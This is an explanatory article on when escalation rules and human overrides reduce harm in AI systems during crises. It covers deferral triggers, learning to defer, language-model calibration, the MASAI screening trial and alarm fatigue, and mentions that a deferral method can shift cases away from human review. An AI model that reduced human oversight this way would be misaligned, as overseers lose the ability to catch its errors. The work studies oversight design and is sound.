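# Escalation rules and human override in AI systems used during crises: when they reduce harm

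## What are escalation rules and overrides, and what must go right for them to prevent harm?

An escalation rule sets out when an artificial intelligence (AI) system must pass a case to a person, which is called escalation. In an override, a person replaces, rejects or halts what the system recommends or does. Hospitals, carmakers, police forces and software companies use both as safeguards, hoping that a person will catch the system's mistakes. Catching them is hardest in a crisis, when cases surge, time is short and the system faces conditions it was not built for.

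In an invented town on a river, a model reads the rain gauges upstream and forecasts the river's level six hours ahead, and the town's software closes roads and texts residents according to the forecast. The highest level in the model's training records is 5.2 metres, and the town's escalation rule requires the software to page the duty forecaster once the river passes that level. One night the gauge at the bridge passes 5.3 metres and keeps rising, while the forecast stays at 5.2. The software pages the forecaster, who looks at the gauge and the rain still falling in the hills, decides that the forecast is wrong, and overrides it by ordering the low streets to evacuate. The town also needs a fallback, which is what the software does if nobody answers the page within, say, ten minutes. It could keep its last forecast or send the evacuation text anyway.

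A real flood model has produced a similarly flat forecast in testing. In *HydroTuring*, a set of physical tests for river models, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a publicly released flood-forecasting model on storms scaled up to ten times the largest. Of 526 mm of added rain, the model sent only 35 mm (7%) into the river, although the simulated soil could hold no more than 320 mm. A simple reference model that conserves water exactly sent between 56% and 100% into the river. The test used the released model with some improvised inputs, so it doesn't establish whether the full forecasting service would miss a real flood. It does show how a model can seem sound in ordinary weather but barely respond to an extreme storm. Flood agencies already rely on human judgement here. *Community HydroAgent* (2026), a proposal for automating forecasters' workflows, describes that judgement as a second safeguard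 that takes years of field experience to acquire.

### Four ways to divide the work

How much depends on the person varies with who acts by default.

| Arrangement | In the flood town | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| The system asks before acting | The software drafts the evacuation text and waits for approval | No warning goes out |
| The system acts unless vetoed | The text goes out in ten minutes unless the forecaster stops it | The warning goes out, right or wrong |
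| The system acts, and calls for help when unsure | The software handles ordinary rises and pages the forecaster above the record | The fallback takes over |
| The system only raises an alarm | The forecaster runs the warnings and the software alerts her to a rise | People carry on as they would have without it |

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in 1978. At one level, the system asks a person before acting, so nothing happens if the person doesn't respond. At the next, it acts unless the person vetoes the action, so it goes ahead if they don't respond. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the scale for implying that more automation must mean less human control. He argues that good designs can have plenty of both. He makes an exception for devices such as airbags and pacemakers, which must act faster than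 any person could step in. Escalation rules can't help with these devices, so their safety has to come from design and testing beforehand.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe a similar scale for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Near the top, the user is an "approver", whom the agent consults when it gets stuck or reaches a risky step. At the top, the user is an "observer" with an off switch. Their main claim is that developers choose the level regardless of the agent's ability, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask. One system can also operate at different levels for different actions. The town might let its software close a riverside footpath without asking but require approval for an evacuation.

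### The chain

Suppose the system is going wrong. For a person to prevent the harm, six things have to go right.

1. The system recognises trouble. In the town, the rule compares the gauge with the record, and it works only if the gauge does.
2. A person notices. The page has to stand out from the night's other messages.
3. That person is free. The forecaster may already be on the phone about a failing dam.
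4. Enough time remains. If the low streets take two hours to empty, a call one hour before the water arrives comes too late for some of them.
5. The person judges better than the system. She may trust the flat forecast, or distrust a correct one.
6. The person can act. She needs the authority to order an evacuation and a control that works.

Organisations tend to take these links for granted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists flawed assumptions about oversight, including that a system will hand over unusual cases and that operators have the authority and means to override it. One of its examples is Polish job centres, where advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so.

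Researchers on human oversight divide the chain differently. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, ask whether the right information reaches the overseer, whether she detects it and interprets it correctly, and whether she can intervene and has a workable way to do so. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) requires that the overseer have causal power, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and "fitting intentions". Intentions are easy to overlook, but a forecaster whose bosses punish false alarms may meet the other three conditions and still fail to act.

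The arithmetic of such a chain is discouraging. If each of the six links holds 90% of the time, and they fail independently of one another, all six hold

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53,

or 53% of the time. Every part works nine times in ten and the whole rescues barely half the cases. To bring the whole chain up to 90%, each link would have to hold about 98.3% of the time. Nor can strong links make up for a weak one: with five links at 90% and one at 50%, the chain holds 30% of the time, and making the other five perfect would raise that only to 50%.

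Safety engineers often cite a more optimistic calculation. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten, and all fail together only once in ten billion. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) pairs a person who spots 80% of laboratory hazards with an AI that spots 70%, and calculates that together they miss only 6%. In both examples, any one safeguard is enough. An escalation needs every step to work, so a failure at any step means the case is missed.

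The optimistic calculation also assumes that the person and the AI make errors independently. If the AI misses every hazard that the person in Radpour's example misses, the pair misses 20% of hazards, the same as the person alone. Radpour, who argues for AI as a second check, calls such correlated errors the most dangerous case.

### Why emergencies strain several links at once

A crisis breaks the assumption that the links fail independently. Suppose each link holds 92% of the time on nine ordinary days and 72% on the tenth, a day of crisis. Averaged over the ten days, each link holds 90% of the time. The chain as a whole holds 61% of the time on the ordinary days and 14% on the day of crisis. With equal numbers of cases each day, the chain's ten-day average is 56%, slightly better than if the links failed independently, so an auditor looking at the average would see no problem. Yet the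 chain fails far more often on the day when the town most needs it. These figures are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, gives a related warning that a set of independent thresholds cannot in general capture the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, partly because one cause can produce several failures.

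Unfamiliar conditions first weaken the system's ability to recognise trouble. Many escalation rules rely on the model's confidence, so they depend on its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a 90% chance of flooding on a hundred occasions, about ninety floods follow. Calibration is seldom perfect even in tests. *A Geometry-Informed Neural Operator surrogate of LISFLOOD-FP for rapid pluvial-fluvial flood forecasting* (2026) describes a fast flood model for the Italian city of Forlì that produced fifty forecasts per event from slightly varied rain and river inputs. The spread among the forecasts should match their typical error, but in the median case it was 0.72 of the error, which means the model was moderately overconfident. A rule that pages someone when the spread passes a limit would therefore page too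 rarely.

Distribution shift, a change in conditions that makes new cases unlike those a model was trained on, makes this worse. It can happen slowly. A 2022 study of intensive-care records, *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested a model trained on patients from 2008–2010 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients from 2017–2019. Per hundred admissions, the model missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without. A pandemic can bring a larger shift within weeks, and a record flood can do so within hours.

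COVID-19 strained several links in the escalation chain at once. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis model in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Between the two periods, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The patients had changed, and nurses were receiving more alerts while working through the first wave of a pandemic. One of the hospitals, at the University of Michigan, paused the alerts after nurses complained of too many.

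Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, and part of the rise in the share may reflect sicker patients, since hospitals had cancelled elective surgery. Even a correct alert takes up a nurse's attention, and many hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, so those responses may not suit a viral disease. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* later found that the model's second version outperformed the original on every measure, though its performance varied widely between institutions. Crises can also increase the demand for human attention outside hospitals. A blackout in San Francisco, for example, caused a spike in driverless taxis' requests for human help.

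Time pressure and high stakes may also weaken the person's judgement, mainly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This bias produces errors of omission, where the person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where the person follows wrong advice. The EU's AI Act names the bias and, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it.

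The effect can be large. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes this worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it did make the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors grew larger. Some earlier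 experiments cited in the paper found more reliance on automation under time pressure, and others found less.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, cites two studies in which hurried people may have stuck with whichever came first, the machine's recommendation or their own decision. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) tended to defer more to wrong advice when the stakes were higher, but this was only a trend. These findings don't show that people in a crisis always defer to the machine, but there is better evidence that they don't reliably correct it.

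### What counts as evidence

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is the right standard for escalation rules and overrides. The best evidence is therefore a comparison of deaths or injuries with and without the safeguard, ideally from a randomized trial. The next best is evidence about delay, where delay is known to cause harm, or about wrong decisions that someone would have acted on. Most laboratory studies measure wrong decisions but not the resulting harm, so they can show that a step in the safeguard is weak but not how many people would be saved by strengthening it.

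Override rates and user satisfaction are only proxies for whether overrides prevent harm. If a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and a person overrides it 50 times, the override rate is 5% whether she corrects all 50 errors or replaces 50 correct outputs with wrong ones. The first leaves no mistakes and the second leaves 100. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the tool was good or the officers were inattentive. Satisfaction is no better a guide, since people may like a system because it seldom interrupts them.

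Much of the evidence also comes from simpler automated systems or from outside crises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on aviation and monitoring studies of automated systems that did not use AI, alongside newer evidence from AI-assisted decisions, and finds that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Gaube and colleagues add that current AI systems are probabilistic and opaque, and that their performance can drift over time. Older results apply to these systems only if the person's job is similar and the system's errors are about as frequent and as easy to spot. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice. The review also raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes people trust generative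 models too much, though none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

For a result to carry over to a crisis, the workload and the time available must also match, and few experiments come close. If people miss a system's errors when they are rested and handling one case, there is little reason to expect them to do better during a surge. But catching the errors under those easy conditions doesn't show that they would catch them during a surge. Findings about human limits, such as how poorly people sustain attention while passively watching a machine, probably carry over better than figures for how often a particular model raises an alarm.

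## How does an AI system decide when to call a person?

The flood town's software pages its forecaster when the river passes 5.2 metres. This is one of several kinds of trigger. Each measures and misses different things, so a careful designer may combine them.

### Five kinds of trigger

With a confidence threshold, the model gives a probability with each output, and the software passes the case to a person if that probability is below a set limit. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on language models' confidence, points out that a model can look well calibrated by reporting its average accuracy for every answer. If a model is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer, the software passes no cases to a person when the limit is 85% and every case when it is 95%.

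*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which raising the confidence limit never makes a model less accurate on the cases it keeps. The condition is that the model is never more accurate on a band of low-confidence cases than on the cases above it. Doku checked this on 10,000 hospital stays that a model had sorted into care pathways. The model chose correctly for 35% of all stays, but for 93% of those where its confidence was at least 0.8. Those made up 3% of the total, so a hospital using that limit would leave the other 97% to its staff.

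A listed danger sign triggers a call to a person, however confident the model is. The town's 5.2-metre rule is an example. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a similar rule for human readers in Swedish breast screening. The readers call a woman back if she reports a symptom such as a lump and they can't safely class her mammogram as normal. Such rules don't need a calibrated model, and anyone can check whether they fired when they should have. But they cover only the dangers someone thought to list, and they fail if the gauge breaks or the patient doesn't mention the lump.

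A test for unfamiliar input compares each new case with the training data and calls a person when the two differ too much. The town's software could check rainfall, soil moisture and river level together, and so detect a combination absent from the training data even if each reading was ordinary by itself. The test can't detect a change in what the readings lead to. If builders pave over a meadow upstream, the same rain causes a higher flood, but the rain gauge readings still look familiar.

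Doku found a failure of this sort in film ratings. The confidence signal was the number of past ratings the model had for a user and a film, a rough measure of familiarity. Doku trained the model on early ratings and tested it on later ones. Setting aside the 10% of predictions with the least data behind them cut the typical error slightly, from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but setting aside 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than keeping everything. Doku's explanation is that tastes had drifted, and the amount of old data did not show whose. A similar signal worked for users with no ratings in the training data, where the problem was missing data. Their error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 as more predictions were set aside. Nobody took over the rejected predictions, so the test shows which cases the rule picked out but not whether a person would have done better.

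The software can also call a person when the outputs of several models, or of repeated runs of one model as in the Forlì flood forecasts, differ too widely. This trigger did better on the drifting film ratings. The error fell from 1.024 to 1.001 without the quarter of predictions on which five versions of the model disagreed most. However, models trained on the same records can all be wrong together. Several models in the flood town might all give the same flat forecast, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the forecast was certain.

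The remaining kind is a learned deferral policy, which predicts the person's errors as well as the model's.

### From rejecting a case to choosing who decides it

Research on when a machine should hand over a decision began with machines that read characters. C. K. Chow studied the problem in 1957 and, in a 1970 paper, formalised the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases. Suppose a mistake carries a penalty of 100 and a rejection a penalty of 10. The machine should then reject any character that it has more than a 10% chance of misreading. No other rule has a lower expected penalty, if the machine's probability estimates are right. But Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, regardless of who handles the rejected case and how well they do it.

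In 2018 Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, which replaces the fixed penalty for calling a person with a model of that person. They showed that a system can be more accurate and fairer if it takes account of the expert's strengths and biases. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag solved a problem with training such systems. The aim is to minimise the number of final mistakes, whether the system or the person makes them, but training adjusts a network in tiny steps that usually leave this number unchanged. They found a smooth measure to minimise instead, which leads to the same best policy.

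Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, explain how it works. The network has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer". Each training example includes the true answer and the answer that the expert gave. Training always pushes up the output for the true answer, and pushes up "defer" only if the expert was right. In use, the case goes to the expert if "defer" comes out highest. A perfectly trained network defers exactly when

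P(expert is right about this case) ≥ P(the model's best answer is right).

An AI system can decide when to call a person by comparing its confidence in its own answer with how often an expert gets similar cases right. At 70% confidence, it keeps a case if the expert is right 60% of the time, but even at 95% confidence it hands the case over if the expert is right 98% of the time.

### When a call is worth its cost

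That comparison treats the expert's time as free and waiting as harmless. With both costs included, a system should escalate when

p(AI error) × L > p(human error) × L + review cost + delay cost,

where L is the loss from a wrong decision. Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold directly: the person's error rate plus (review cost + delay cost) / L. If review and delay cost nothing, this becomes the learning-to-defer rule, and if the person's error rate is the same for every case, it becomes Chow's fixed price.

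Suppose a wrong decision does 100 units of harm, the person errs 5% of the time, a review adds 2 units and the usual delay adds 1. Escalating then does 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 units of harm on average, so the system should call a person when its own chance of error exceeds 8%.

| Situation | Expected loss from human error | Review cost | Delay cost | Call when AI error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8% |
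| Emergency: waiting is costly | 5 | 2 | 20 | 27% |
| Emergency, and the person is overloaded | 15 | 2 | 20 | 37% |

In the last row, overload has raised the person's error rate to 15%. A system that is wrong a third of the time should then carry on without her, because calling her would do more harm than it would prevent. Higher stakes lower the threshold. If the harm from a wrong decision on the ordinary day were 1,000, the threshold would fall to 5.3%, barely above the person's own error rate. In a real emergency, the stakes and the harm from delay may well both rise, so the threshold can move either way.

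### The threshold moves while the estimate fails

A town that kept its ordinary 8% threshold through the overloaded emergency would call the forecaster too often. If the software has a 20% chance of getting a decision wrong, leaving the decision to the software has an expected loss of 20, compared with 37 for escalating it. Each such call also takes the forecaster away from other cases, and the resulting queue can further increase the loss from delay.

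A crisis doesn't always call for fewer escalations. If a record storm raises the software's chance of error on a decision from 6% to 50%, the software should refer that decision to the forecaster even under the 37% rule, though it needn't have on an ordinary day. But the software may still estimate the chance at 6%. It would then keep the decision at any threshold from 8% to 37%, with an expected loss of 50 instead of 37.

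A smaller bias does damage in the same way. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) analyses a simpler cost rule, in which the person is always right and delay adds no cost, and proves that any steady bias in the model's confidence raises the expected cost. If a model overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points, a rule to escalate at an 8% chance of error takes effect only when the true chance is 18%.

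Training a second model to spot the first one's mistakes runs into the same problem. Doku tried this on the film ratings, counting an error as large if it would rank among the worst 5% in the training data. Among the later ratings, the share of large errors nearly tripled to 14%, and the detector got worse at finding them. Its score fell from 0.71 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

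A designer who expects a crisis therefore has good reason to keep some listed danger signs alongside any confidence threshold. The 5.2-metre rule depends on the gauge, so it triggers in a record flood even if the model's error estimate is badly wrong. The rule is still crude, because it doesn't account for whether the forecaster is overloaded.

### Tired people and clustered errors

The other half of the rule, the person's error rate, also changes during a shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In the cost rule, an 11-point rise in the person's error rate raises the threshold by the same amount. Most deferral systems treat the expert's accuracy as fixed.

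Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks an expert's recent record and handles more cases itself when the expert is doing badly. They tested it on image labelling, using simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Overall accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with ordinary learning to defer. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, but with only 200 answers from each person, the smallest gain was too uncertain to count as an improvement. They also tested the system on chest X-rays and hate speech, but only with simulated experts, and they exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue in the X-ray test to make differences between the methods easier to see.

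An AI system can also consider how tired a person is before calling her. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. The paper's system counts the cases it has already sent to a person and weighs each new call against the worse answers it may cause later. It beat earlier methods on four sets of images, whatever share of the cases the person handled. But the people in these tests were simulated. Their accuracy rose during a short warm-up and then fell, in one set of images to between 40% and 50%, and did not recover until the next session. Real radiologists may not tire in this pattern.

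A more basic reason for caution about using these systems in a crisis is that Mou and colleagues assume the task stays the same while the expert changes. Under distribution shift, the model may be getting worse too. A system that tracks only the expert's decline would then move cases from a tired person to a failing model. Mou and colleagues warn that their method can reduce human oversight when the model errs. The system also learns how the expert is doing only from the cases it sends her, so if it stops sending them, it can't detect that she has recovered.

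A system's own recent mistakes are another useful signal, because errors tend to cluster. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result may mislead it again. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether past incidents help to predict new ones, using logs of real coding agents and a benchmark of 9,017 agent decisions, 270 of which were failures. In both datasets, a model that used earlier incidents predicted later ones better than a matching model that did not. This exploratory result suggests that a rule that evaluates each step in isolation ignores useful information, though the incident labels in the coding logs are provisional.

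Yan and colleagues then trained a policy for taking control back from an agent, this time entirely in simulation. When the agent started in charge, the simulated person held control 46% of the time. That share rose to 74% when they made incidents 1.5 times as contagious, and fell to 1% when they halved the contagion. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level reduced the person's share from 76% to 14%. A crisis can raise both contagion and cost, which have opposite effects on how long the person holds control. The simulation assumes that the supervisor sees every incident immediately, and it excludes emergency stops.

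### Is a language model's stated confidence good enough?

A language model can report how sure it is, but it may not follow a prompt that tells it to answer if it is at least 75% sure and otherwise pass the question on. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with short factual questions on small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models responded strongly to an explicit option to abstain, but hardly at all to the threshold. With the 75% threshold in the prompt, adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point.

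Larger models respond to the threshold they are given, but not accurately. Moon cites a test in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. In another, four frontier models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% each would have scored better by never answering.

A safer design has software, rather than the model, decide when to call a person. The software reads the model's confidence, corrects it against past results and applies the threshold. The correction can help a great deal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16 to 27 percentage points for the confidence that four models put into words, and 3 to 11 points for an externally corrected measure. But the correction is based on old cases, and it may not work on new ones. When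 Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the external threshold did worse at 75% than offering the model the option "I abstain". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) likewise offers no guarantee that its correction holds when the dataset changes. Early in a crisis, the results needed for a new correction don't exist yet.

Training can teach a model to weigh the risk of an error against the burden of asking a person for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, along with a note on how accurate a simple rule was for similar cases. The models differed widely in when they asked for help. GPT-5-mini tended to act even when its accuracy was not much better than a coin toss, while GPT-5-nano escalated about half the time even when its accuracy was 91%. After training on worked examples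 of how to weigh the two, a version of Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice about whether to escalate almost every time, even in a field it had not trained on. When the researchers removed the note, it invented accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. The model had learned to use an error estimate but still needed to be given a good one.

These were small or older models, and some newer ones estimate their accuracy much better. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 7 to 8 points for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5, and more than 15 points for the other 16 language models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found two models that beat its human tester at judging their own multiple-choice answers, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

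A model that estimates its chances of success well on one task may not do so on a harder one. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a frontier model for its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only nine of them, or 10%. Of the 17 that it rated between 70% and 79%, it resolved three.

Overconfidence of this kind is especially harmful at the high thresholds that suit an emergency. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined wrong answers from six laboratories' models on questions whose evidence was hard to find. Under the original scoring, 120 of the 167 wrong answers (72%) had a stated confidence above 80%, though a provisional rescoring lowered the share to about half. Confidence above 80% means a stated chance of error below 20%, so none of those answers would have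 reached a person under the emergency thresholds of 27% and 37%, although some would have under the ordinary day's 8% threshold.

Stated confidence is more useful for ranking cases. When a conjecture the model resolved was paired with one it didn't, the model had rated the resolved one higher about 71% of the time. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated marking, found that small models agreed with human markers much less on low-confidence answers than on the rest. Those answers were the right ones to pass on, although they went to a larger model rather than a person. A short-staffed team could therefore use confidence to choose which cases to review first, even if it couldn't rely on it to identify which cases were safe to skip.

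### MASAI: one reader or two?

The best evidence from practice comes from breast screening, where a risk score triggered a second reading. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), an AI system scored each examination in one group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about a tenth of the total. Two radiologists also read any examination the AI couldn't process.

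The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, at almost the same false-positive rate. AI-supported screening used 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 used in standard screening.

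Some cancers found by screening might never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without in the final results, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. The share of cancers that screening caught was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported fewer missed cancers with AI support, 82 against 93, but chance could easily explain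 that difference.

So fewer human readings did not lead to clearly worse outcomes, which strongly supports using a score to direct people's attention. It is harder to tell how much the score itself contributed, because the radiologists could see it and the AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more. The extra cancers may owe as much to those marks as to the second reader. Lång and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening, so more than half would have gone to a single reader.

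MASAI also never left a mammogram to the AI alone. A Spanish team did leave some to the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but the number of women called back rose by nearly as much.

Breast screening is an easy case for the cost rule. A second reading can usually wait, so delay does little harm. The radiologists were experienced: 14 of the 16 had worked in breast imaging for more than five years. The AI's developers had also calibrated the score so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each level, which kept demand for second readings predictable. A crisis can upset these conditions, as the jump in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic showed. MASAI can't show whether its threshold would still work well if high scores doubled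 while half the radiologists were away.

If the AI failed completely, every examination would go back to two readers, and the workload would rise by 79%, based on the trial's figures. A screening clinic could postpone some of those readings, but an emergency department that had cut its staff to match the lighter workload could not.

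## Do people stop responding when alarms are frequent?

Even a well-chosen trigger is useless if nobody responds to the alert. Suppose the flood town's software has paged the forecaster forty times this winter and the river has never flooded. She may take longer to check the forty-first page. Hospitals call this problem alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response to alarms that people attribute to hearing too many of them. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) cites a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) count of more than 500 alarm-related deaths over five years, with alarm fatigue as a contributing factor.

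The term "alarm fatigue" assumes a cause, but a slow response has at least three possible explanations. People may become desensitised to a repeated alarm, as they do to a ticking clock. They may be overloaded, able to answer any one of the alarms if it came alone but unable to sort through all of them at once. Or they may reasonably put other work first because most alarms have meant nothing.

| Explanation | When response should weaken | What should help |
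|---|---|---|
| Desensitisation | Over time, even if the alarm is as accurate as ever | Retiring old alarms, or changing how they look and sound |
| Overload | When many alarms or difficult cases arrive together | Fewer alarms at once, or more staff |
| Reasonable inference | For kinds of alarm that seldom matter | More accurate alarms, and distinct signals for serious dangers |

### Most alarms for a rare danger are false

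Imagine a monitor that watches for an event present in 1 case in 1,000. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it sounds in 90% of the cases where the event is present. Its specificity is 95%, so it stays silent in 95% of the cases where the event is absent. In 100,000 cases there are 100 events, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also sounds in 5% of the 99,900 cases without the event, which makes 4,995 false alarms. The share of its alarms that are right is

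90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%.

A nurse who assumes that an alarm is false will be right about 98% of the time. If each check takes two minutes, answering all 5,085 alarms takes about 170 hours, or nearly two hours for each real event. That may still be worthwhile if the event is a cardiac arrest, but it leaves less time to care for other patients.

A more sensitive monitor would barely help, because even catching all 100 events would leave the share of correct alarms just under 2%. Specificity matters far more, and it would have to reach about 99.9% before half the alarms were correct.

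A crisis can raise or lower the share of alarms that are right. If the event becomes ten times as common, about 15% of alarms are right, and a nurse who responds as if the share were still 2% will be too slow. But if the crisis also brings unfamiliar patients who lower the monitor's specificity to 80%, the share falls to about 4%. She hears more alarms in both cases, and she may not know for some time which kind of crisis she is in.

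### Nurses on camera

In laboratory experiments, people quickly learn to ignore alarms or answer them more slowly when many are false. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) tested whether this happens in hospitals. The researchers put up to six cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital and recorded 36 nurses and 5,070 alarms over 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and either led to treatment or a consultation, or should have.

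By that standard, 87% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care were non-actionable, as were 99% of those on an ordinary ward. About three-quarters of the intensive care alarms were correct about the child's condition, but most of those still required no action. Making such a monitor more accurate therefore might not make its alarms much more useful.

The researchers then measured how long the nurse took to enter or look into the room when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They grouped these response times by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

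| Recent non-actionable alarms | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response took ten times as long after 80 or more such alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median showed no clear trend, but the slowest responses became much slower as alarms increased.

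This pattern fits desensitisation, but it fits reasonable inference equally well. The alarms a nurse had heard all came from the same child, so after eighty useless ones the nurse had reason to expect that the next would be useless too. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were, so overload is also possible. In intensive care, the results for the group with the most alarms rest on only 27 responses. Four of the nurses also said they had responded faster because of the cameras.

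The same team's larger study, published in 2017, covered 551 hours of video from a medical ward, with 100 children and 38 nurses. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the children's monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50, or about one in 235, were actionable. This time the researchers could adjust for other influences, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. The kind of alarm had a large effect, with nurses typically taking 1.2 minutes to respond to an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes to respond to others.

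Desensitisation to alarms in general can't easily explain that gap, since the same nurses heard both kinds. Other differences in response time look like judgement. Nurses came faster to children whose earlier alarms had needed intervention (5.5 minutes against 10.7). They came more slowly when family was in the room (11.7 minutes against 6.3), perhaps because they expected a parent to call out. The researchers suggest that nurses combine such cues to judge intuitively how likely it is that a life is in danger.

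Those estimates seem to have been good. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, puts the average response to actionable alarms at under one minute. But that average covers at most 50 such alarms, so it is a poor guide to how often a disastrous delay would occur.

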